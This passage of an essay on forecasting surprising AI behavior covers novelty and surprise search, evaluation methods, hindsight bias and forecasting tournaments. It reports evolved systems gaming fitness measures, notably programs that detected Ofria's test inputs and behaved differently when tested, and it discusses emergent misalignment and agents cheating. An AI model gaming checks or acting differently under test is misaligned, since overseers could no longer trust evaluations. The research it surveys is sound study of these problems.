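5. Copy the most novel candidates with small random changes and start again, stopping if a robot happens to reach the goal.

As a formula, the third step is:

novelty of x = (1/k) × sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbors

Suppose that three earlier robots finished at (2, 6), (2, 5) and (3, 6), all in a dead end near the goal at (2, 9). Two new robots, A and B, then finish in different parts of the maze. With k = 2 and ordinary straight-line distances (Lehman and Stanley square them), the scores are:

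| New robot | Distance to the goal | Distances to the two nearest neighbors | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (2, 7) | 2.0 | 1.00 and 1.41 | 1.21 |
| B, at (8, 3) | 8.5 | 5.83 and 6.32 | 6.08 |

A search for the goal would keep A, while novelty search keeps B. If B enters the archive, the next robot to finish at (8, 3) is zero distance from B and 5.83 from its next neighbor, so its novelty is only 2.92. Returning to the same place lowers the score, which pushes the search toward other places.

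Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs. In the easier maze, novelty search and the search for the goal both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robot trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the search for the goal.

These results depended on the maze having an outer wall. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of it, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, but these new positions outside the maze didn't help solve it. The search for the goal did no better, with 2 successes.

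How the researcher describes behavior also affects the results of novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in quite different parts of the maze could count as identical, and the search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs. But it worked well with a much longer description, which recorded the robot's position 200 times along the way, and with most coarser ones. When they divided the maze into 16 squares and recorded only the square where the robot finished, the search still worked but took about three times as long. Success seems to depend on whether the description separates behaviors that lead toward a solution from those that don't, and the researcher has to choose the description before knowing which behaviors those are.

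### Surprise search

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) proposed rewarding candidates for being unexpected instead of new. Modirshanechi and colleagues used sequences of shapes to distinguish surprise from novelty, and Gravina's team used a card game. A player who has seen a different card every time expects another new one, and is surprised only when a card repeats.

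Their program needs at least two earlier generations to make a prediction. It sorts the finishing positions in each generation into groups, follows the center of each group from one generation to the next, and assumes that the center will move by the same amount again. A robot's surprise score is its average distance from the nearest predicted positions, of which the researchers used one or two. (The score is a distance, not a probability, so it can't be converted into bits.)

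For example, if a single group's center was at (2, 3) two generations ago and at (2, 5) in the last one, the program predicts (2, 7). A robot that finishes there has a surprise score of zero, even if no robot has been there before. A robot that goes back to (2, 3) has a score of 4, although the place is not new. Surprise search can therefore reward a return to familiar places, which novelty search discourages.

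Gravina and colleagues compared the methods on four hand-designed mazes, running each method 100 times per maze. In the easiest maze, surprise search always succeeded, and a search for the goal failed 29 times. In the two hardest, the search for the goal never succeeded. The table gives the number of successful runs in the three harder mazes. The last column covers a version of surprise search that makes no prediction and instead measures distance from the centers of the current groups.

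| Maze | Novelty search | Surprise search | Surprise search without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 93 | 99 | 61 |
| Very hard | 85 | 99 | 88 |
| Extremely hard | 48 | 67 | 39 |

They also ran each method 50 times on each of 60 computer-generated mazes. Surprise search succeeded more often than novelty search in 40% of these mazes and less often in 8%, and the two tied in the rest.

The comparison on the designed mazes slightly favors surprise search. Gravina and colleagues tuned both methods for each maze, but they chose from about two dozen combinations of settings for surprise search and only six for novelty search. The generated mazes are a fairer test because the settings stayed the same throughout.

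Prediction doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage either. In the generated mazes, the version without prediction beat novelty search in 35% of mazes and lost in 20%, so part of the benefit may come from sorting robots into groups. Still, full surprise search beat the version without prediction in 45% of the mazes and lost in 11%. A version that used random points as its predictions beat novelty search in only 1% of mazes, so deviation from a bad prediction is apparently a poor guide to where to look. Gravina and colleagues say they don't know why their method works so well, and suggest that revisiting a place with a different, often larger, network may help.

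Both methods include a very simple observer, which is an archive in novelty search and a predictor in surprise search. A robot's score changes when the archive or predictor changes, so the second robot at (8, 3) scored differently from the first even though it did exactly the same thing. This fits the view that surprise is a relation between a system and a limited predictor, which here is a few lines of readable code.

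But this built-in observer's predictions can differ from the designer's expectations. A robot that finishes in an odd corner may be far from where the program predicted and still not interest anyone watching. Many of the results that have most astonished researchers came from programs that used an ordinary fitness function and were not designed to search for surprises.

### Thirty-two stories about digital evolution

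Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected stories of this kind from people who work with evolutionary programs. They asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, which they sorted into four groups:

- **Misspecified fitness functions**, where the search maximized what the researcher measured but not what the researcher wanted. The boat race in CoastRunners would fit here, although that program did not use evolution.
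- **Unintended debugging**, where the search exploited a bug. A program that played the Atari game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had made a different version, didn't know of the bug either.
- **Exceeded expectations**, where the solution was legitimate but better than anyone had thought possible. One team asked for a way for a six-legged robot to walk without its feet ever touching the ground, assuming there was none. The robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.
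- **Convergence with biology**, where the result resembled something in nature. Tom Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, before anything interesting happened. Parasites and defenses against them evolved the first time it ran without crashing.

One of the stories describes the event that led to novelty search. Stanley was breeding pictures by hand, choosing which ones would have offspring, when the eyes of an alien face moved down and began to look like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make.

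How much the designer could have known beforehand varies a lot between these stories. Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that jump, and measured the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the measure to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they fell over head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. The first mistake was easy to make, but the second looks more avoidable, because Krcah had just seen that tall bodies could beat a measure of height and could have asked what they would do under the new one.

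Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs adapt to high mutation rates, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He made the inputs random, but speeds still rose because some programs now only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did these tasks half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards.

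Ofria had all the information he needed to foresee the first surprise, since he had written the test himself. But he hadn't worked out that the test favored any program that behaved differently while being tested. Turing attributed this sort of surprise to doing too few calculations. The second surprise was harder to foresee, but a designer who had just seen programs get past one test could reasonably have expected them to get past its replacement.

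Adrian Thompson's circuit better supports the view that some surprises are unavoidable. Thompson used evolution to connect the parts of a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. When he disabled the parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, which should have made no difference, the circuit performed worse. It apparently relied on subtle electromagnetic effects between components, and it worked only on that chip and at the temperature of the laboratory. No circuit diagram would have included these effects, so careful study of the design could hardly have revealed them. Yet Thompson could have predicted, more generally, that the circuit might not work elsewhere, because the search had tested circuits on only one chip in one room.

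Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of the stories they collected that surprise is common in digital evolution. The collection can't establish this, because the organizers asked only for surprises. If the people who replied had run 1,000 experiments between them, the 90 surprises they reported would be 9% of the total. If they had run 100,000, it would be 0.09%. The true number of surprises may also be higher than 90, because researchers usually fix the bug and leave the episode out of the published paper, and they can't report an exploit they never noticed.

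It is equally hard to tell how surprising each result was. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience and warn readers about hindsight bias. The warning is fair, but people can also remember a result as more surprising than it was, and nobody can calculate a surprisal without probabilities written down beforehand. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would help more with measuring how common surprises are than with measuring how surprising each one was.

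The stories are more useful as a guide to kinds of surprise. Suppose a designer who has read them thinks there is a 50% chance that the search will exploit some loophole in a new fitness function, split equally among 20 possible loopholes. If the search exploits one of them, finding any loophole carries one bit of surprisal, and finding that particular one carries 5.3 bits. Experience seems to help in a similar way. Lehman and colleagues write that seasoned researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although even they sometimes get comical results when they first try a new simulation.

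### Searching for unknown abilities in AI systems

Jeff Clune, one of the organizers of that collection, later helped apply the same ideas to language models. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a "scientist" language model invent tasks for a "subject" model. The same model could fill both roles.

The method resembles novelty search. The program keeps an archive of tasks. In each round, the scientist reads a sample of them and writes a new kind of task as a short piece of code, with instructions and a way of scoring the answer. The program then finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and a language model decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". The subject attempts the task five times and passes if it succeeds at least three times.

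With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about $450. GPT-4o failed some very easy tasks. It answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, yet it solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. About 20% of the scientist's proposals still counted as new at the end of the run, so the search was far from exhausting what it could find.

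Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks to be clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring. Agreement was worst on very difficult tasks. Reviewers thought the subject's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder, while the automatic scores hardly fell. This is a serious weakness in a search for surprising abilities, because false reports of success are most likely on very difficult tasks. One published success looks doubtful for this reason. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three flat views, and it answered with a square pyramid 3 units high and a total height of 5, without saying what made up the other 2 units.

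Lu and colleagues found it harder to choose the surprising results than to generate them. They first asked members of the public to mark the tasks whose results surprised them, and the participants marked around 37%. The researchers concluded that even people who had used language models had no shared idea of what such a model should be able to do. They then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but its choices often didn't match their own. Finally, three researchers picked the published examples by hand, so the examples reflect what surprised those three, even though the search for new tasks was automatic.

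The choice of scientist also affects what the search finds. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones, many on topics such as quantum-inspired biology and languages for aliens. When GPT-4o invented tasks for a much weaker model, Llama3-8B, the topics were similar to those it had chosen when testing itself. Lu and colleagues found that three shorter runs with different seeds covered much the same topics, and they call the result a stable "capability signature" of the subject. But the similarity may largely reflect the scientist, since the same model invented the tasks every time.

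The published results allow a rough estimate of how much such an archive improves forecasts, which its length alone does not show. GPT-4o passed about 89% of the 1,330 tasks, so a forecaster who knew only that figure would have an expected surprisal of 0.49 bits per task. Lu and colleagues also sorted the tasks into 25 groups, with pass rates from 55% for advanced mathematics to 100% for legal texts and several others. A forecaster who knew each group's rate would have an expected surprisal of 0.41 bits, about one-sixth less. This reduction is probably an overestimate, because the rates are tested on the same tasks that produced them, and because the text used for grouping included whether GPT-4o had passed.

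The archive helps somewhat with predicting other systems. Llama3-8B attempted the tasks invented for GPT-4o, and almost all the tasks it could do were ones GPT-4o could also do. If GPT-4o had failed a task, someone could predict fairly safely that the weaker model would fail it too. A developer worried about the next, stronger model would get more use from predictions in the other direction, from a weaker model to a stronger one.

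Later researchers have tried to build the forecast into the search. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had a language model divide mathematics into 78 abilities and write 8,529 tasks to test them. Their program places the abilities on a map, with similar ones close together, and fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the scores measured so far. The fitted model predicts a score for every untested ability and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. One version of the program tests the most uncertain ability next, updates the predictions and repeats.

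This model makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong, which a list of examples doesn't. But when a Gaussian process has fixed settings, its uncertainty about a point depends only on which points have been tested, not on their scores. A search that always tests the most uncertain point therefore picks the ability least like those already tested, much as novelty search would. The method also assumes that similar abilities have similar scores. Afkanpour and colleagues cite evidence that this is usually true, but the most surprising failures are often the exceptions, such as a wrong answer to simple arithmetic from a model that can solve a long logic puzzle.

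*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a program trained to write image questions that a target model answers incorrectly. The paper reports that the program's questions covered 126 skills, compared with at most 109 for other methods, and that 11 of the 126 appeared in no other method's questions. The target failed about 50% of the questions on those 11 skills, only slightly above its 48% failure rate on all the program's questions, so the main gain was in coverage. The other methods found six skills that the program missed.

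*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) most directly tests whether a search improves forecasts. The researchers looked for harmless rewordings that make a Qwen language model get a question wrong. They already had a score, calculated from activity inside the network and fitted to failures caused by six known families of rewording. They fixed this score in advance and took 241 exam questions that the model had answered correctly and that they had not used in the fitting. A program then generated and scored 25,691 rewordings without knowing whether the model would answer them correctly. When the researchers checked the answers, they found that the score had helped identify individual failures, but the search had found no new family of rewordings that reliably caused them. A developer could use the score to forecast failures on new questions, but could still warn people about only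 the original six families.

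## What forecasts recorded in advance show about the observer's share

People who have just learned the result of an experiment are poor judges of how surprising it was, because knowing the result changes what they think they would have predicted. To measure how much of a surprise came from the observer, researchers have to collect forecasts before the forecasters know the result. Few have done this for AI behavior, and some of them recorded only part of the data needed.

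### What knowing the outcome does to a forecast

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper) reports the classic experiments on this problem. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, followed by four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage, but each was told that a different outcome had occurred, so three of the four were told something false.

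In one version, students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%, although it never happened. In all 24 such comparisons across Fischhoff's six versions, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

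Some of this change might be reasonable, since learning that the Gurkas won teaches a person something about mountain warfare. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When students had to guess what uninformed students at other universities had answered, the error was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8.

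Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was larger for unlikely outcomes. For a rare event, doubling the odds removes almost one bit of surprisal. If memory works the same way, an evaluator who gave cheating a 1% chance will later believe they gave it about 2%, so its surprisal will seem to have been 5.7 bits instead of 6.6.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkas won rated it 4.11. Someone investigating an AI incident also knows the outcome, so the one warning sign that mattered stands out from dozens of others.

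People also misremember forecasts they actually made. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed hadn't.

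FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of hindsight bias and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. The size of the bias may therefore depend on the people and the questions, but writing a forecast down in advance removes the problem whatever its size. Otherwise, hindsight makes almost any result look foreseeable, which makes the view that surprise comes from the observer look stronger than it is.

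### A procedure for measuring avoidable surprise

Expected surprisal can be split into entropy, remaining error and avoidable surprise, which suggests a way to measure the avoidable part. Each step relies on an assumption that could be wrong.

1. List the possible outcomes before the run, including one called "anything else". This assumes that a judge can later assign each run to exactly one outcome without stretching the definitions.
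2. Record the observer's probability for each outcome, with the date and the information the observer had. This assumes that people write down what they believe and not what will look good later.
3. Score the probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as surprisal, and average the scores. This assumes that the forecasts cover enough separate events for luck to even out.
4. Run the system many times and use the frequencies to estimate the entropy. This assumes that the system and the conditions stay the same, and that one run doesn't affect the next.
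5. Score rival forecasters and subtract the best rival's average surprisal from the observer's. The difference estimates the avoidable surprise, assuming that the rival had the same information, time and computing power.

The choice of scoring rule in step 3 matters more than it may seem. Suppose an observer believes that the coding agent will cheat in 8% of its runs, and an evaluator grades forecasts by their absolute error. If the observer writes down a probability q, the error is 1 − q when the agent cheats and q when it doesn't, so the observer expects

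0.08 × (1 − q) + 0.92 × q = 0.08 + 0.84q

This is lowest when q is zero, so the rule would reward the observer for saying that the agent never cheats, which the observer doesn't believe. Expected surprisal and expected squared error are both lowest at q = 0.08, so they reward the honest answer.

An evaluator can estimate avoidable surprise without step 4, because the entropy is the same for both forecasters and cancels out. The entropy is still useful because it shows whether anybody with the stated information could do much better than the best rival. For one-time events, such as the training of a developer's largest model, an evaluator can compare forecasters but can't measure the entropy.

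The trial also needs enough runs. If the true cheating rate is 8%, there is a 43% chance that the agent never cheats in ten runs, in which case an observer who forecast 1% scores better than one who forecast 5%. In the long run, the 5% forecast scores better by an average of 0.131 bits per run, but scores vary so much between runs that an evaluator needs about 100 runs for this advantage to reach twice its standard error.

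Luck also affects the choice of rival. If 16 people guess at random on four yes-or-no questions, on average one of them gets all four right. An evaluator who then picks the best scorer as the rival will conclude that everyone else's errors were avoidable, even though everyone was guessing. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing the rival on one set of questions and comparing scores on another.

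### Asking researchers before publishing a result

A survey about emergent misalignment used part of this procedure. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, meaning that they trained it further on a small, specialized set of examples, to write insecure code. The model then became broadly misaligned, including on questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident.

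After the result was announced, some people said it was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post about the reaction, quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers, as answering that before publishing, the team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the results, and they had not expected them. In a summer 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Evans called it a "little survey" and said he wasn't really aware of any theory or argument that had predicted the effect.

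The survey is good evidence against the claim that everyone expected the result. It is weaker evidence of how large the surprise was, because someone who gave the result a 30% chance and someone who gave it a 0.1% chance would both say they didn't expect it. The first person's surprisal would be 1.7 bits and the second's would be 10.

Later experiments suggest that doubt was reasonable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a successful replication with GPT-4o. Training on insecure code increased misalignment on all six benchmarks, including by 23.1 percentage points on the one for deception. The researchers then gave 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, the same kind of training with two random seeds each. Only two became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, so a good forecast of that outcome for a model picked at random from the group would have been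 about 17%. Someone who gave GPT-4o the same 17% chance would have had 2.6 bits of surprisal at its result without making an obvious mistake.

Some of the variation now looks predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning and used it to predict fine-grained alignment scores afterward, much as Howe used a precursor to forecast when an ability would appear. However, researchers normally have to fit this kind of predictor to models already fine-tuned this way, and nobody had results from such models before the first experiment. Forecasters in early 2025 therefore probably couldn't have avoided some errors that are avoidable in 2026.

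A language model can also serve as the rival forecaster. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the outcomes of only 51.9% of research ideas. After fine-tuning on the results of past ideas, it reached 77% on later ones. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% on the same data. Past results evidently contain information that a forecaster not trained on them doesn't use, so some errors about new experiments are avoidable with extra training. But accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so these percentages don't show how many bits of surprise the training removed.

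### What people infer from one answer to the next

Ordinary users make forecasts whenever they decide whether to trust a language model with a task. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how users make these forecasts by collecting 19,000 examples of people who saw what a model got right or wrong and then judged where else it might succeed. The examples covered 79 tasks from the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench.

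People's judgments followed consistent patterns, and the researchers could predict them with language-processing software. The models' successes didn't follow the same patterns. As a result, when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people chose to give them.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a user gains one point for each task a model does correctly and loses ten for each mistake. They have seen a weak model fail at hard questions, so they give it only 20 simple tasks out of 100. It gets 19 right, and the user gains 9 points. They have seen a stronger model succeed at hard questions, so they expect it to be right 97% of the time and give it all 100 tasks. It gets 90 right, and the user loses 10 points. The stronger model may be far better overall, but the weaker one did what the user expected.

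Forecasting 97% instead of 90% adds only 0.08 bits to the user's expected surprisal per task. That error was enough to turn a gain into a loss, because the user needed the model to be right at least 91% of the time to break even. The size of a forecasting error in bits is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does.

People expect of AI what they would expect of a person, and a person who solves a hard puzzle can usually do simple arithmetic. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o could solve a logic puzzle with 17 clues and fail at a short sum. Because people's mistaken inferences are consistent, someone with enough data on where the model succeeds could correct for them. This part of the surprise therefore seems avoidable for a company with such data, but less so for a customer who has seen five answers.

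### A forecasting tournament and its results

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress in AI as a whole, although users can expect too much of a particular model. The evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which reviews a tournament the institute held in 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, weapons and other risks. The institute now knows the outcomes of 38.

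Four of the AI questions were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU, and QuALITY (reading long passages), and the year in which an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, and the surprisal of that probability.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Surprisal | Superforecasters' probability | Surprisal |
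|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Average | 24.6% | 2.2 bits | 9.7% | 3.7 bits |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Their average surprisal was 1.5 bits higher than the experts'. The tournament was partly a test of whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so the superforecasters had a chance to hear the experts' arguments. If both groups had the same information, the 1.5-bit difference is an estimate of the superforecasters' avoidable surprise.

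That estimate is shaky, though, because the four results aren't independent. Faster general progress in language models would raise all the scores at once, so the four good forecasts may be closer to one good forecast about AI.

The climate questions give another reason for caution, because forecasters expected too much progress there and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. That tendency may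 have had little to do with understanding either field better.

Across all resolved questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

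Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, and even the median did not beat the trend rule. Anybody in 2022 could have applied the trend rule in a few minutes, so at least some of the individuals' error was avoidable.

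The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. A rule can outperform other forecasts over 38 questions and still do much worse on the four where something unusual happened, so the rules' overall success doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the AI results.

One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will have much more surprisal than the experts, 6.6 bits to 3.5. If he hasn't, they will have slightly less, 0.01 bits to 0.14. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the questions resolved so far and beliefs about long-term risks, so these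 scores aren't enough to determine whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### The acceleration of research at Anthropic

Many forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic between August and October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

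METR also thought that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

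The public wording is consistent with 1.97, so the complaint is about the uncertainty Anthropic left out. A reader could have taken "not yet" to mean anything from a 60% chance to near certainty that the factor was below two. If the factor was really above two, a reader who assumed a 60% chance would have 1.3 bits of surprisal, and one who assumed 99% would have 6.6. A published probability would have removed the ambiguity and mattered for policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

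The true factor is still uncertain, so nobody can score even a precise forecast exactly. METR's main calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wrote that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

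Still, most known forecasts were too low. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks it points to much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected. Cotra (2026) calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

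Mowshowitz was not surprised, and writes that anyone making a major update now had previously made a mistake. That is probably too harsh on people outside the company. As he points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump, and it took the scores of unreleased models to rule this out. Outsiders couldn't have used those scores.

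Outsiders did have some warning. About six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. A forecaster who still expected 1.2 times in October was ignoring public evidence, though the same forecast made in January may have been fair given what was available then.

### Behavior that nobody listed

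Forecasters in the tournament knew what they were forecasting, but many surprises about AI behavior involve outcomes that nobody had thought to list, such as the CoastRunners boat circling in its lagoon. An "anything else" option is meant to cover these cases, but an observer has little evidence for choosing its probability.

Suppose an observer lists the things the coding agent might do and leaves 2% for anything else. The agent then does something unlisted in 10% of its runs. Each case costs the observer −log₂ 0.02 = 5.64 bits of surprisal, compared with 3.32 for someone who had left 10%. If the observer divided the remaining probability correctly among the listed behaviors, the expected error from the bad allowance is

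0.10 × log₂ (0.10 / 0.02) + 0.90 × log₂ (0.90 / 0.98) = 0.12 bits per run

An allowance of 20%, which is twice too high, would have cost 0.05 bits per run.

An evaluator can use past runs to estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind of behavior. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Turing's, showed that the chance of seeing a new kind of thing is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared only once. If 1,000 runs include 30 odd behaviors that occurred once each, a sensible estimate is about 3%. This method works only while the system and its tasks stay the same, so it is of little use for a system that nobody has built yet.

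"Anything else" also makes the score easy to abuse. An observer who lists nothing and gives it 100% will never have any surprisal, despite predicting nothing. Evaluators can prevent this by giving every forecaster the same list, but a common list hides the skill of a rival who thought of something the others missed. Suppose that rival gives the new behavior 4% and leaves 2% for everything else, while the observer leaves 2% for both together. If the behavior occurs and the evaluator counts it as unlisted, the rival leads 6% to 2%, or by 1.6 bits. If the evaluator adds it to the list, the observer's 2% must be split, and there is no rule for how to do that. An even split puts the rival ahead 4% to 1%, or by 2 bits.

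Another approach is to ask for predictions without giving a list. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated version. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads a complete set of training examples and predicts up to four behaviors that fine-tuning on it would cause, or predicts no notable change. The same model then judges how well each prediction matches what the fine-tuned model did. A strong match scores 1, a partial match 0.5, a weak match 0.2 and no match 0. The surprise score is one minus the highest match score, so a dataset whose effect the auditor only partly predicted has a surprise score of 0.5.

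In a multiple-choice version, three GPT-5.6 models read the same kind of dataset and choose from eight behaviors, and the surprise score is the share that choose wrongly. Random guessing would be wrong 88% of the time. If a dataset scores high on the open question and low on multiple choice, its effect may be hard to think of but easy to recognize once named. But the two versions use different auditors, and the multiple-choice prompt also states that every dataset causes one of the behaviors, so the list of options is only one possible reason for the difference.

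Neither version uses probabilities, so the scores aren't surprisal. The open version also reintroduces a risk of hindsight bias, because the judge sees the fine-tuned model's responses before it grades the auditor's predictions. Seeing the responses helps the judge recognize a correct prediction in unfamiliar words, but could also lead it to read a vague prediction as a good one.

Failure to list an outcome was most clearly avoidable when a rival had already named it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low. METR (2026) objected in a May review that the company had missed the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research. Six months later, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while people were still doing much of the work. If Mowshowitz is right that METR's team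 did not expect substantial acceleration either, the team had named the possibility but still thought it unlikely.

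## How avoidable surprise can be reduced

Developers can detect some abilities early by scoring partial progress or by searching automatically for abilities nobody thought to test. They can also watch for precursors during training. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) hopes this will let developers intervene before unsafe behavior forms. These methods mostly concern what a system can do. Before releasing a system, a developer also needs to know how often it will misbehave among millions of users, which tasks it will fail at, and what to do about behavior nobody can forecast.

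### Rare behavior in heavy use

A test can be perfectly representative and still be too small. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in a million queries on average. If queries are independent, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs on average once per million queries, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1% in 10,000 test queries. In 10 million queries in real use, the chance is over 99.99%, and the developer should expect about ten cases. A developer who sees no cases in testing and forecasts none in use is making an avoidable error, because they know roughly how heavily people will use the system.

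*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test query. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. But a language model samples its words, so each query has some chance of producing the behavior, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. Two queries may both get refusals in a test even if one has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behavior and the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Researchers can calculate this probability from the model's word probabilities or estimate it by asking the same question many times.

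Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method concentrates on those:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set.
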